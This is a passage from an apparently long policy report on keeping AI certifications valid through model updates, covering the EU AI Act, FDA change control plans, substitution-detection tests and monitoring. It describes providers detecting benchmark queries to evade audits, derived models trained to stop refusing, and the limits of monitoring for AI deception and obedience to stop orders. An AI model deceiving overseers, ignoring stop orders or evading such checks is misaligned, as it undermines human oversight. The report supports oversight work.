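37 ÷ 42.8 ≈ 0.86 a year,

or one every 14 months for a typical service. The true rate may well be higher, because the researchers counted only large, sudden shifts. On the other hand, no provider confirmed any of the 37, and the method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware. It also needs data that only 23% of the services on one large marketplace returned.

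The later method by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues needs only the text of the model's answers. It uses requests for which two different next tokens are almost equally likely, so a tiny change in the model can make one clearly more likely than the other. To find these requests, the tester sends many random ones three times each, with the model's deliberate randomness turned down as far as possible, and keeps those that produce more than one answer. If such a request later produces only one answer, the model has probably changed. The researchers tried the method on 131 services, and it cost about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest text-only method. An assessor could record these answers on the day of the assessment and give them to the authority for later checks.

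It is harder to catch a provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for this:

1. Send 200 requests and collect the replies.
2. Run a copy of the advertised model and calculate how surprising each reply is to it. A token with probability p has a surprise of −log p.
3. Adjust for settings that affect all the replies, such as how randomly the service chooses its words.
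4. Count the replies that are still far more surprising than expected, and raise an alarm if there are more of them than honest settings would produce.

For step 4, the score of a reply is

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation,

and the test counts replies with z above 3. Across 26 apparently honest services, the false-alarm rate was never higher than 6.9%. When a different model wrote 10% of the replies, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But in one setting it never noticed that the previous version of the same model was writing 10% of the replies, and it noticed only 7% of the time when the share was 25%. For a list of approved versions, this is a serious weakness, because an older version is a likely substitute.

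False alarms add up if an authority checks many services. Suppose it tests 1,000, of which 20 cheat, with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It will correctly flag 18 services and wrongly flag 49, so only about 27% of the alarms will be real. An alarm therefore justifies investigating a service but isn't enough to remove it from the list.

*API-TAIL* is also designed to allow for differences in settings and default system prompts, since an honest provider may choose its own. This suits a customer who suspects overcharging, but a safety authority needs to know about a new system prompt even when the weights are the same. It would therefore have to calibrate the test to the assessed settings. Outsiders also cannot run the test on a closed model such as GPT-6 Sol, because they do not have a copy.

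A provider that wants to cheat can also try to recognise the test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers providers that detect benchmark questions and send them to the right model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore recommends testing with requests that look like ordinary traffic. Testers also face a legal obstacle. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way.

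#### Hashes and cryptographic proof

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. If anyone changes a single bit of a model's weights, the hash will almost certainly be different. The hosting company Replicate identifies each version of a model by its hash and keeps old versions available, which no other company in Abraham and Bucknall's sample does. An assessor can record the hash of the version it assessed, and a customer can ask for that version. But a customer who cannot inspect Replicate's computers still has to trust the company to run the version it names.

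Hardware attestation can reduce this need for trust. A secure processor calculates a hash of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key built into the chip. The customer verifies the signature and compares the hash with the one on the list. The hash would have to cover the filters and system prompt as well as the weights. The customer also has to trust the chip, and even certified chips can have flaws, as Infineon's did.

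Mathematical proofs don't need special hardware, but they are slow. Chauvin and colleagues describe zkLLM, which can prove that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the model's weights. A proof takes several minutes for a model with 13 billion weights, which is small by current standards. At three minutes each, proving 5,000 answers a day would take 250 hours of computing. The authority could instead choose a random 1% of the answers for the provider to prove, which would take two and a half hours, as long as the provider did not know in advance which ones would be chosen. Another method, TOPLOC, needs much less computing but also depends on the provider's cooperation.

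### Open-weight models

Anyone can alter an open-weight model after an authority has listed it. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) found about 2,700 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that were tagged as derived from the four small models it studied. Developers had made some to write code and others to guard against harmful content, and had trained a few to stop refusing harmful requests. At $300,000 per limited audit, assessing all 2,700 would cost $810 million, and new ones would keep appearing.

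An authority can realistically list only particular files, identified by their hashes. Such a listing does not cover derived models, even if their names include the original's name. It also cannot stop a criminal from using an altered copy.

If an agency runs an open-weight model itself, it avoids much of the risk that the model will change after assessment. It can download the listed file, check its hash and keep using it for years. The advantage is much smaller if another company hosts the model. Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes, 34 of which affected open-weight models. Two hosts they contacted declined to give details.

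If an agency keeps using the same model file, the model's flaws remain, and the agency has to decide for itself when to replace it. The agency also has to supply its own filters, system prompt and tools, so the listing should state whether the assessor tested the weights alone.

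## Rules for keeping a listing valid through updates

An authority that lists an AI system has to decide which updates leave the listing valid. If every change needs a new assessment, the list will usually be out of date, as the lag formula shows. If no change does, a vendor can have one model assessed and supply another. Common Criteria sorts changes into minor and major, while FedRAMP mostly asks for notice. The EU and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, let a vendor describe future updates in the original assessment. Some researchers want listings to lapse automatically when the system changes too much.

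### Substantial modification in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, a substantial modification is a change to a high-risk system, after it has gone on sale or into use, that satisfies this test:

not planned in the original assessment, and (affects compliance or changes the purpose).

"Compliance" here means meeting the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight. A planned change is therefore not a substantial modification, even if it is large, and neither is an unplanned bug fix that doesn't affect the system's compliance or purpose.

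Under Article 43(4), a substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment even if only its current user will keep using it (European Commission, *Article 43*, online edition). For systems that continue to learn after release, a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. A program that adjusts itself every night from caseworkers' corrections could qualify for this exemption, provided it stays within the limits the provider assessed.

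The exemption does not clearly cover a provider that replaces one fixed model with another, because neither model learns in use. But the definition excludes planned changes of any kind, so the provider can get the same result by planning the replacement in the original assessment.

The EU borrowed the idea of a substantial change from its rules on ordinary products. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that under those rules a change is substantial, roughly, if it takes the product outside the original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk. The maker does not have to repeat tests of anything the change leaves unaffected. This could greatly reduce retesting for a machine with a new guard on its blade. It reduces retesting less when the new part is a language model, which may affect every answer.

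### One model update under the rule

Suppose the benefits agency's assistant now recommends who should receive money, which makes it high-risk. The vendor wants to replace the underlying model with a newer one. In the original assessment, it planned for such replacements on two conditions: the new model must wrongly recommend refusal in no more than 2% of 5,000 old cases, and caseworkers must still be able to override it. The vendor would proceed as follows:

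1. It runs the new model on the 5,000 cases. If the model makes 80 wrongful refusals (1.6%) and the override works, the change is within the plan and needs no new assessment.
2. If the model makes 130 (2.6%), the change is outside the plan. The vendor must then ask whether it affects compliance. Accuracy is one of the requirements, so it probably does.
3. If the plan never mentioned replacing the model, the vendor has to ask the same question even at 1.6%. It would have to consider robustness and human oversight as well as accuracy.
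4. The vendor also checks the purpose. If the agency starts using the assistant to look for fraud, the purpose has changed. If the agency made that change itself, it may become the provider and take on the provider's duties.

For most of the uses the Act lists, the vendor also carries out the new assessment that a substantial modification requires. The same company therefore writes the plan, decides whether an update is substantial, and reassesses the updated system.

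Many ordinary updates are harder to classify. In a paper for the research centre CERRE, Schnurr works through several changes to a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs at a retailer. CERRE's members, including Apple and Microsoft, supported or commented on the series the paper belongs to, but the examples do not favour either side.

| Change to the hiring tool | Is it substantial? |
|---|---|
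| The retailer also uses it for promotions, with staff attendance data and video analysis | Probably, if the original assessment did not anticipate this |
| The retailer uses it for all job roles | Unclear: it affects more people, but the software is the same |
| The retailer retrains it on the last 12 months of applications | Unclear: accuracy may shift between groups of applicants |
| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off in the vendor's settings menu | Unclear: the risk may change although the code and training data do not |
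| The vendor replaces the underlying model, and accuracy changes significantly | Depends on what the original assessment anticipated |

As Schnurr points out, the provider can choose strategically how much to include in the original assessment. A plan consisting only of "we will install newer models" would exempt almost every change if an authority accepted it. The benefits vendor's plan is much more useful because it sets a 2% limit, and anyone with the 5,000 cases can check whether an update met it. An authority that wants such plans to constrain updates should therefore require a measurable limit for each planned change.

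Even a properly planned update can cause problems in another product. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before an operation and another uses the score to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its system as planned, and its scores for elderly patients become more accurate. But the second vendor tuned its alarms to the old scores, so its system may now miss patients who are getting worse. Neither vendor has made a substantial modification. The hospital could catch this by testing the two systems together after each update, if the vendors tell it about their updates.

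### When there is no fixed system to compare

The EU procedure compares an updated system with the one the provider originally assessed. Ferrario (2026) argues in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* that this presupposes an answer to the difficult question of when an updated system is still the same system. In Ferrario's example, a hospital uses AI to sort emergency patients into high and low priority. During an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains the system overnight for about a month and adds constraints to make it fairer to older patients. The hospital's engineers make further changes that the provider does not oversee. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists that the system is the same, but the system's explanations of individual decisions have become useless and many clinicians no longer trust it.

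Ferrario defines a system by its function, the requirements it must meet, and how well it meets them, and counts it as a different system if any of these changes. This test is clearer than counting changed lines of code, and it would catch the useless explanations. Read literally, though, it would make every improved version a new system, so somebody still has to decide how much change to tolerate.

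The difficulty is greater for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps using other software. An agent that keeps notes on past cases may treat a claimant differently in June than it did in January, even though nobody has updated it. *AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. That seems right, because an old assessment is not much use to a claimant if the vendor cannot tell how the agent's decisions have changed since.

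General-purpose assistants usually have no original conformity assessment, so, as Schnurr notes, the comparison has no starting point. A company that builds a tool for ranking job applicants on top of a general assistant becomes the provider of a new high-risk system and has to assess it. It is less clear what happens if personnel staff paste CVs into the general assistant and ask it to compare them. A very strict rule would turn thousands of ordinary customers into providers, while a lax one would leave the same kind of decision without assessment.

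Companies that build on a general model also need to know when it changes. Under the amended Act, a provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its model must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. But when a third party turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original vendor has no duty to help if it had clearly ruled out that use. A benefits agency should therefore read the vendor's terms before using a general assistant to decide claims.

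### EU standards and deadlines

The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, finalized their delay until December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did not change the definition of substantial modification or Article 43(4).

The amendment also gives older systems a longer grace period. If a vendor has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The grace period spares vendors from redoing finished products, but it also encourages them to release systems early and then change them as little as possible. A vendor might put off a useful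 redesign because the improved version would need an assessment.

Technical standards are late as well. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has officially recognised, is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had completed one harmonised standard, and the rest were still in development.

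That standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as requirements and guidance for organisations that provide AI systems, in any sector. It became applicable on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Good quality management should help a vendor keep track of its updates, but the missing standards on accuracy, robustness, human oversight and cybersecurity would be more useful for deciding whether an update has affected compliance.

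Outsiders also have trouble following the work on standards. On 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to ensure that the standards bodies were more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Commission also has to publish a template for post-release monitoring by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply. In June its AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. Until they appear, vendors have to decide for themselves whether an update is routine or counts as a substantial modification.

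### The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices

The FDA probably has more experience than any other authority in listing AI products that change. By early 2026 its public list of AI-enabled medical devices had more than 1,300 entries, the earliest from 1995. Many of the devices analyse scans. The FDA has authorised the listed products for sale, so an entry is much stronger evidence than one in Canada's register.

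The FDA cleared most of these devices through a procedure called 510(k), which relies on similarity to earlier devices. The maker names a predicate, which is a device already legally on the market, and shows that the new device has the same intended use and is at least as safe and effective. If the technology differs, the maker must also show that the differences don't raise new kinds of safety questions. This is quicker than proving safety and effectiveness from scratch, and it often requires no new study on patients.

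Similarity can weaken over several generations, however. Suppose the first program finds 95% of fractures, and reviewers treat a drop of one percentage point as too small to matter. If each new program is one point worse than its predicate, the fifth successor finds only

95 − 5 × 1 = 90%

of fractures, although every single comparison looked acceptable. An AI list that compared each version only with the previous one would have the same problem.

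#### Change control plans

Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. Ferrario and Hatherley describe two main parts of the agency's original framework: the kinds of change the maker expects to make and the methods it will use to make them safely. The FDA's later guidance also asks for an assessment of the plan's benefits and risks. Once the plan is approved, the maker can install updates that follow it without submitting a new application, but other significant changes still need one.

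Take a program that flags possible brain bleeds on scans. Its plan might allow the maker to retrain it for new scanners if it still finds at least 90% of bleeds and does not raise more false alarms. The second condition matters because a program that flagged every scan would find every bleed. If the retrained version finds 920 bleeds in 1,000 suitable scans, the 95% range is

92% ± 1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 90.3% to 93.7%.

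The whole range is above 90%, so the maker can release the update if the false-alarm rate is also acceptable. The maker could not use the same plan to make the program look for tumours.

The plan resembles the EU's exemption for planned changes, but the FDA reviews it before authorising the device, whereas a provider under the AI Act usually approves its own plan. US law also limits the gradual weakening of standards. If a later device's predicate has a change control plan, the maker must compare the later device with the version of the predicate that the FDA originally authorised, not one changed under the plan.

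A general model is harder to control in this way. Doctors can usually establish whether a scan shows a bleed, but the benefits assistant answers thousands of questions, many with several acceptable answers, and an update meant to improve answers on one subject can make answers on another worse. Its vendor could still write a good plan for a narrow part of the job. For example, the plan could limit how often the assistant quotes a wrong benefit rate, which is easy to check against the official table. A limit on "misleading advice" would depend much more on who did the grading.

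#### Recalls

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, published in the journal *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025, examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised up to November 2024. It found 182 recalls, affecting 60 devices:

60 ÷ 950 ≈ 6.3%.

About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement. A recall often means that the maker corrects the software, so the 60 recalled products were not necessarily withdrawn from hospitals.

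Most of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation, meaning a test of how well they worked on patients or patients' data. A lack of reported validation is a plausible warning sign, but other factors may explain part of its link to recalls. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for over 90% of the recalls, perhaps because more hospitals used their products or because they reported problems more readily.

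The timing of the recalls suggests that an authority should review a new product within months instead of waiting for a five-year certificate to expire. The share of early recalls may be somewhat misleading, though, because the number of AI devices has grown quickly and many in the sample were too new to have had a late recall. The study also did not compare devices with and without change control plans, so it cannot show whether the plans prevent harm.

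### How live certification would work

The EU and FDA procedures mostly begin when a vendor decides to make a change. Live certification would add continuous checks. Brundage and colleagues propose that a certificate should state which kinds of change would require a new evaluation and which conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how the vendor delivers the service. If any of these conditions stopped holding, the authority would flag or downgrade the certificate until someone reviewed it. Information security and aviation already have milder versions of this.

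For the benefits assistant, the procedure could look like this:

1. The authority lists the assessed version with a measurable limit for each property, for example a disclosure rate below 0.1%.
2. The vendor gives notice of an update and tests the old and new versions side by side.
3. If every result is within its limit, the authority adds the new version to the listing. If not, the listing changes to "under review".
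4. Between updates, software keeps checking the service and alerts the authority when a result crosses a limit.
5. The listing ends on a fixed date unless the vendor has renewed it.

To make this work, the vendor would have to supply much more than a description of the product.

| Data from the vendor | When | What the authority can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers for the weights, system prompt, filters, tools and settings | At every change | Check whether the assessed version is still in use |
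| Results of the same tests on the old and new versions | Before release | Compare them with the limits |
| Serious incidents and newly discovered attacks | Within days | Order a retest or suspend the listing |
| Counts of leaks, wrong answers and failed stop orders | Continuously | Notice gradual changes |
| The revised safety argument and its evidence | With every version | Find claims that depend on old tests |

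Some parts of an assessment need repeating more often than others. Brundage and colleagues suggest thoroughly reviewing things that change slowly, such as management and safety culture, once or twice a year. A new release or serious incident would trigger its own review, and software would continuously monitor settings and the model's behaviour. This is much cheaper than repeating the whole assessment whenever the vendor adjusts a filter.

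A downgrade could begin by stopping new purchases and switching off the riskiest functions, so that agencies keep the basic service while the vendor fixes the problem. If every agency had to stop using the assistant at once, claimants might wait weeks for answers, and the authority would be reluctant to act, as FedRAMP was with GCC High. For a serious leak, the authority would still need the power to suspend the whole product immediately.

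### Safety cases revised with each version

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, made up of claims, evidence for them, and the reasoning that connects the two. Engineers have long used safety cases for aircraft and nuclear plants, whose designs stay fairly stable. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapts them to AI and proposes revising them whenever the developer changes or tests the system.

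Suppose one claim in the safety case is that the assistant does not show claimants other people's records. The argument is that a leak would require two separate barriers to fail: the database returns only the logged-in claimant's file, and the model refuses requests for anyone else's. The evidence is a test of the database permissions and 3,000 test requests to version 4 of the model. When the vendor installs version 5, the permissions test still applies, but the 3,000 requests need repeating. If version 5 also comes with a search tool that reaches the database by another route, the permissions test is out of date too.

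The main benefit is that the vendor and the authority can see which tests an update has invalidated. They may also notice that an apparently small change has removed a barrier that several claims depended on. A plain list of test scores would not show this.

Lee and colleagues describe three parts of a system for managing such cases. A "builder" helps the developer write and update the argument, a "validator" lets a government body or accredited assessor check it, and a "registry" stores the approved versions. Automatic revision is risky because software can replace "version 4" with "version 5" throughout the document without anyone repeating a test, so each piece of evidence should be labelled with its own date and the version it applies to.

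The method also depends on finding out about changes soon enough. Lee and colleagues note that the application's owner often has no control over updates to a model that another company supplies. Monitoring can catch some of these changes, but a contract requiring the supplier to announce them would be more dependable.

### Choosing what triggers a review

Brundage and colleagues admit that there is no consensus on how large a change should trigger recertification. Financial auditors use accepted thresholds for what counts as a material error, but AI assessors have no equivalent. A trigger that is too sensitive produces false alarms, while one that is not sensitive enough lets the system get worse before anybody reacts.

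Suppose the assistant normally gives a wrong answer to 3% of questions, and software sends it 1,000 fresh test questions a day. If the authority raised an alarm whenever the result was high enough to occur by chance on 5% of days, an unchanged assistant would cause about

365 × 0.05 ≈ 18 false alarms a year.

An alarm threshold that chance would reach on only 0.1% of days would produce about one false alarm every three years. That threshold would be roughly 4.7% wrong answers. If a bad update raised the true rate to 5%, the daily test would have about a 68% chance of detecting it on the first day. But if the rate rose only to 3.5%, detection would take about 45 days on average. Combining several weeks of results would detect such small changes sooner.

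The authority should compare each new version with the one it originally assessed, and keep the total decline within a fixed limit. Comparing each version only with the last one would miss a slow decline, for the same reason as in the fracture example. The authority also needs several separate triggers, because an update that halved wrong answers but made the assistant ignore stop orders should not pass just because its average score improved.

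Users may need to know about changes that are too small for a formal review. Ferrario and Hatherley propose telling them only when a change passes a threshold that matters for their work. If wrong answers about housing rose from 3% to 4% and the limit for a review was 5%, the listing could remain valid. The agency could still warn the caseworkers who handle housing claims to check those answers more carefully.

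### Who watches, and what nobody can watch

The vendor holds most of the necessary data and has the most to lose from a downgrade. It could classify a significant update as routine or leave failures out of its daily count, so the authority needs some evidence of its own. The authority could send test questions through ordinary customer accounts, ask agencies for their error reports, and compare what the vendor declares with what the service does.

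The agencies' real conversations would be especially informative, but they contain claimants' health problems, debts and family disputes. Sending all of them to a central authority would create a new target for thieves. An agency could instead check a random sample on its own premises and report only the totals. If reviewers took five minutes for each of 100 conversations a day, this would need about

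100 × 5 ÷ 60 ≈ 8.3 hours of work,

or roughly one full-time employee.

Rare failures are much harder to monitor. If the assistant discloses a record in one conversation out of 10,000, a daily sample of 100 would contain such a case about once every 100 days. Staff may not issue a stop order for months, so the agency has no ordinary data on whether the assistant would obey one and must keep issuing unannounced test orders.

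Honesty is even harder to check, because monitoring can show that an answer was wrong but usually not whether it was a lie. Reviewers are also likely to miss a useful fact that the assistant left out, unless they know the claimant's situation well. An automatic downgrade would therefore work for wrong benefit rates but fail for many kinds of deception. If the listing had only one overall status, a buyer could easily assume that an assistant was honest because it had raised no alarms.

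The authority could avoid this by giving each property its own status. An entry might show that disclosure is monitored continuously, that stop orders were last tested three months ago, and that the evidence on honesty comes from an older version. This would be less convenient than a single green mark, but an agency could see which tests it needed to repeat.

### The cost to small vendors

Continuous certification favours large companies because much of the work costs the same however many customers a vendor has. A yearly reassessment at $300,000, the low estimate for a limited audit, would cost 10% of revenue for a company with revenue of $3 million and 0.01% for one with $3 billion. The small company would also have to pay for monitoring, notices and revised safety cases.

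The EU's July amendment reduces some of this burden by letting smaller companies use a simplified form for their technical documentation and meet some of the quality management rules more simply. Shorter paperwork is a sensible concession, but an assessor needs as many trials to support a given failure rate for a small vendor as for a large one, so an easier test would give the small vendor's customers weaker protection.

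Sharing the work would be better. If 20 small vendors build on the same model, the authority could test each new version of it once and publish the results. Each vendor would then test only its own instructions, filters and tools, as well as how they work with the new model. At $300,000 for the shared test and $50,000 for each vendor's part, the total would be

300,000 + 20 × 50,000 = $1.3 million,

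compared with $6 million for 20 separate assessments. The $50,000 is only an assumption, and the real cost would depend on how much each vendor had added to the model.

### Expiry and removal

A listing needs an expiry date even if the product never changes, because attackers keep improving. Claude Opus 5 did much worse against a stronger automated attacker, although the model was the same. A rule requiring review only after updates would not have triggered one in this case. A 510(k) clearance has no expiry date, so the FDA relies on reports, inspections and recalls to find later problems.

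Different evidence should expire at different times. A review of the vendor's management might remain useful for a year, while a test against known attacks might need repeating every three months. The authority could also make a test result expire early if someone publishes a much better attack. It should set expiry dates before it knows which products will pass, because otherwise a popular vendor would have a strong reason to press for an extension.

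When a listing ends, the authority should publish the reason. The vendor may have stopped selling the product, failed a test or left a letter unanswered, and a buyer who still uses the product needs to know which. The old entry should stay visible, with the last assessed version and the date its status changed. An agency could then check whether its earlier decisions relied on a version that later failed, and reopen the affected claims.
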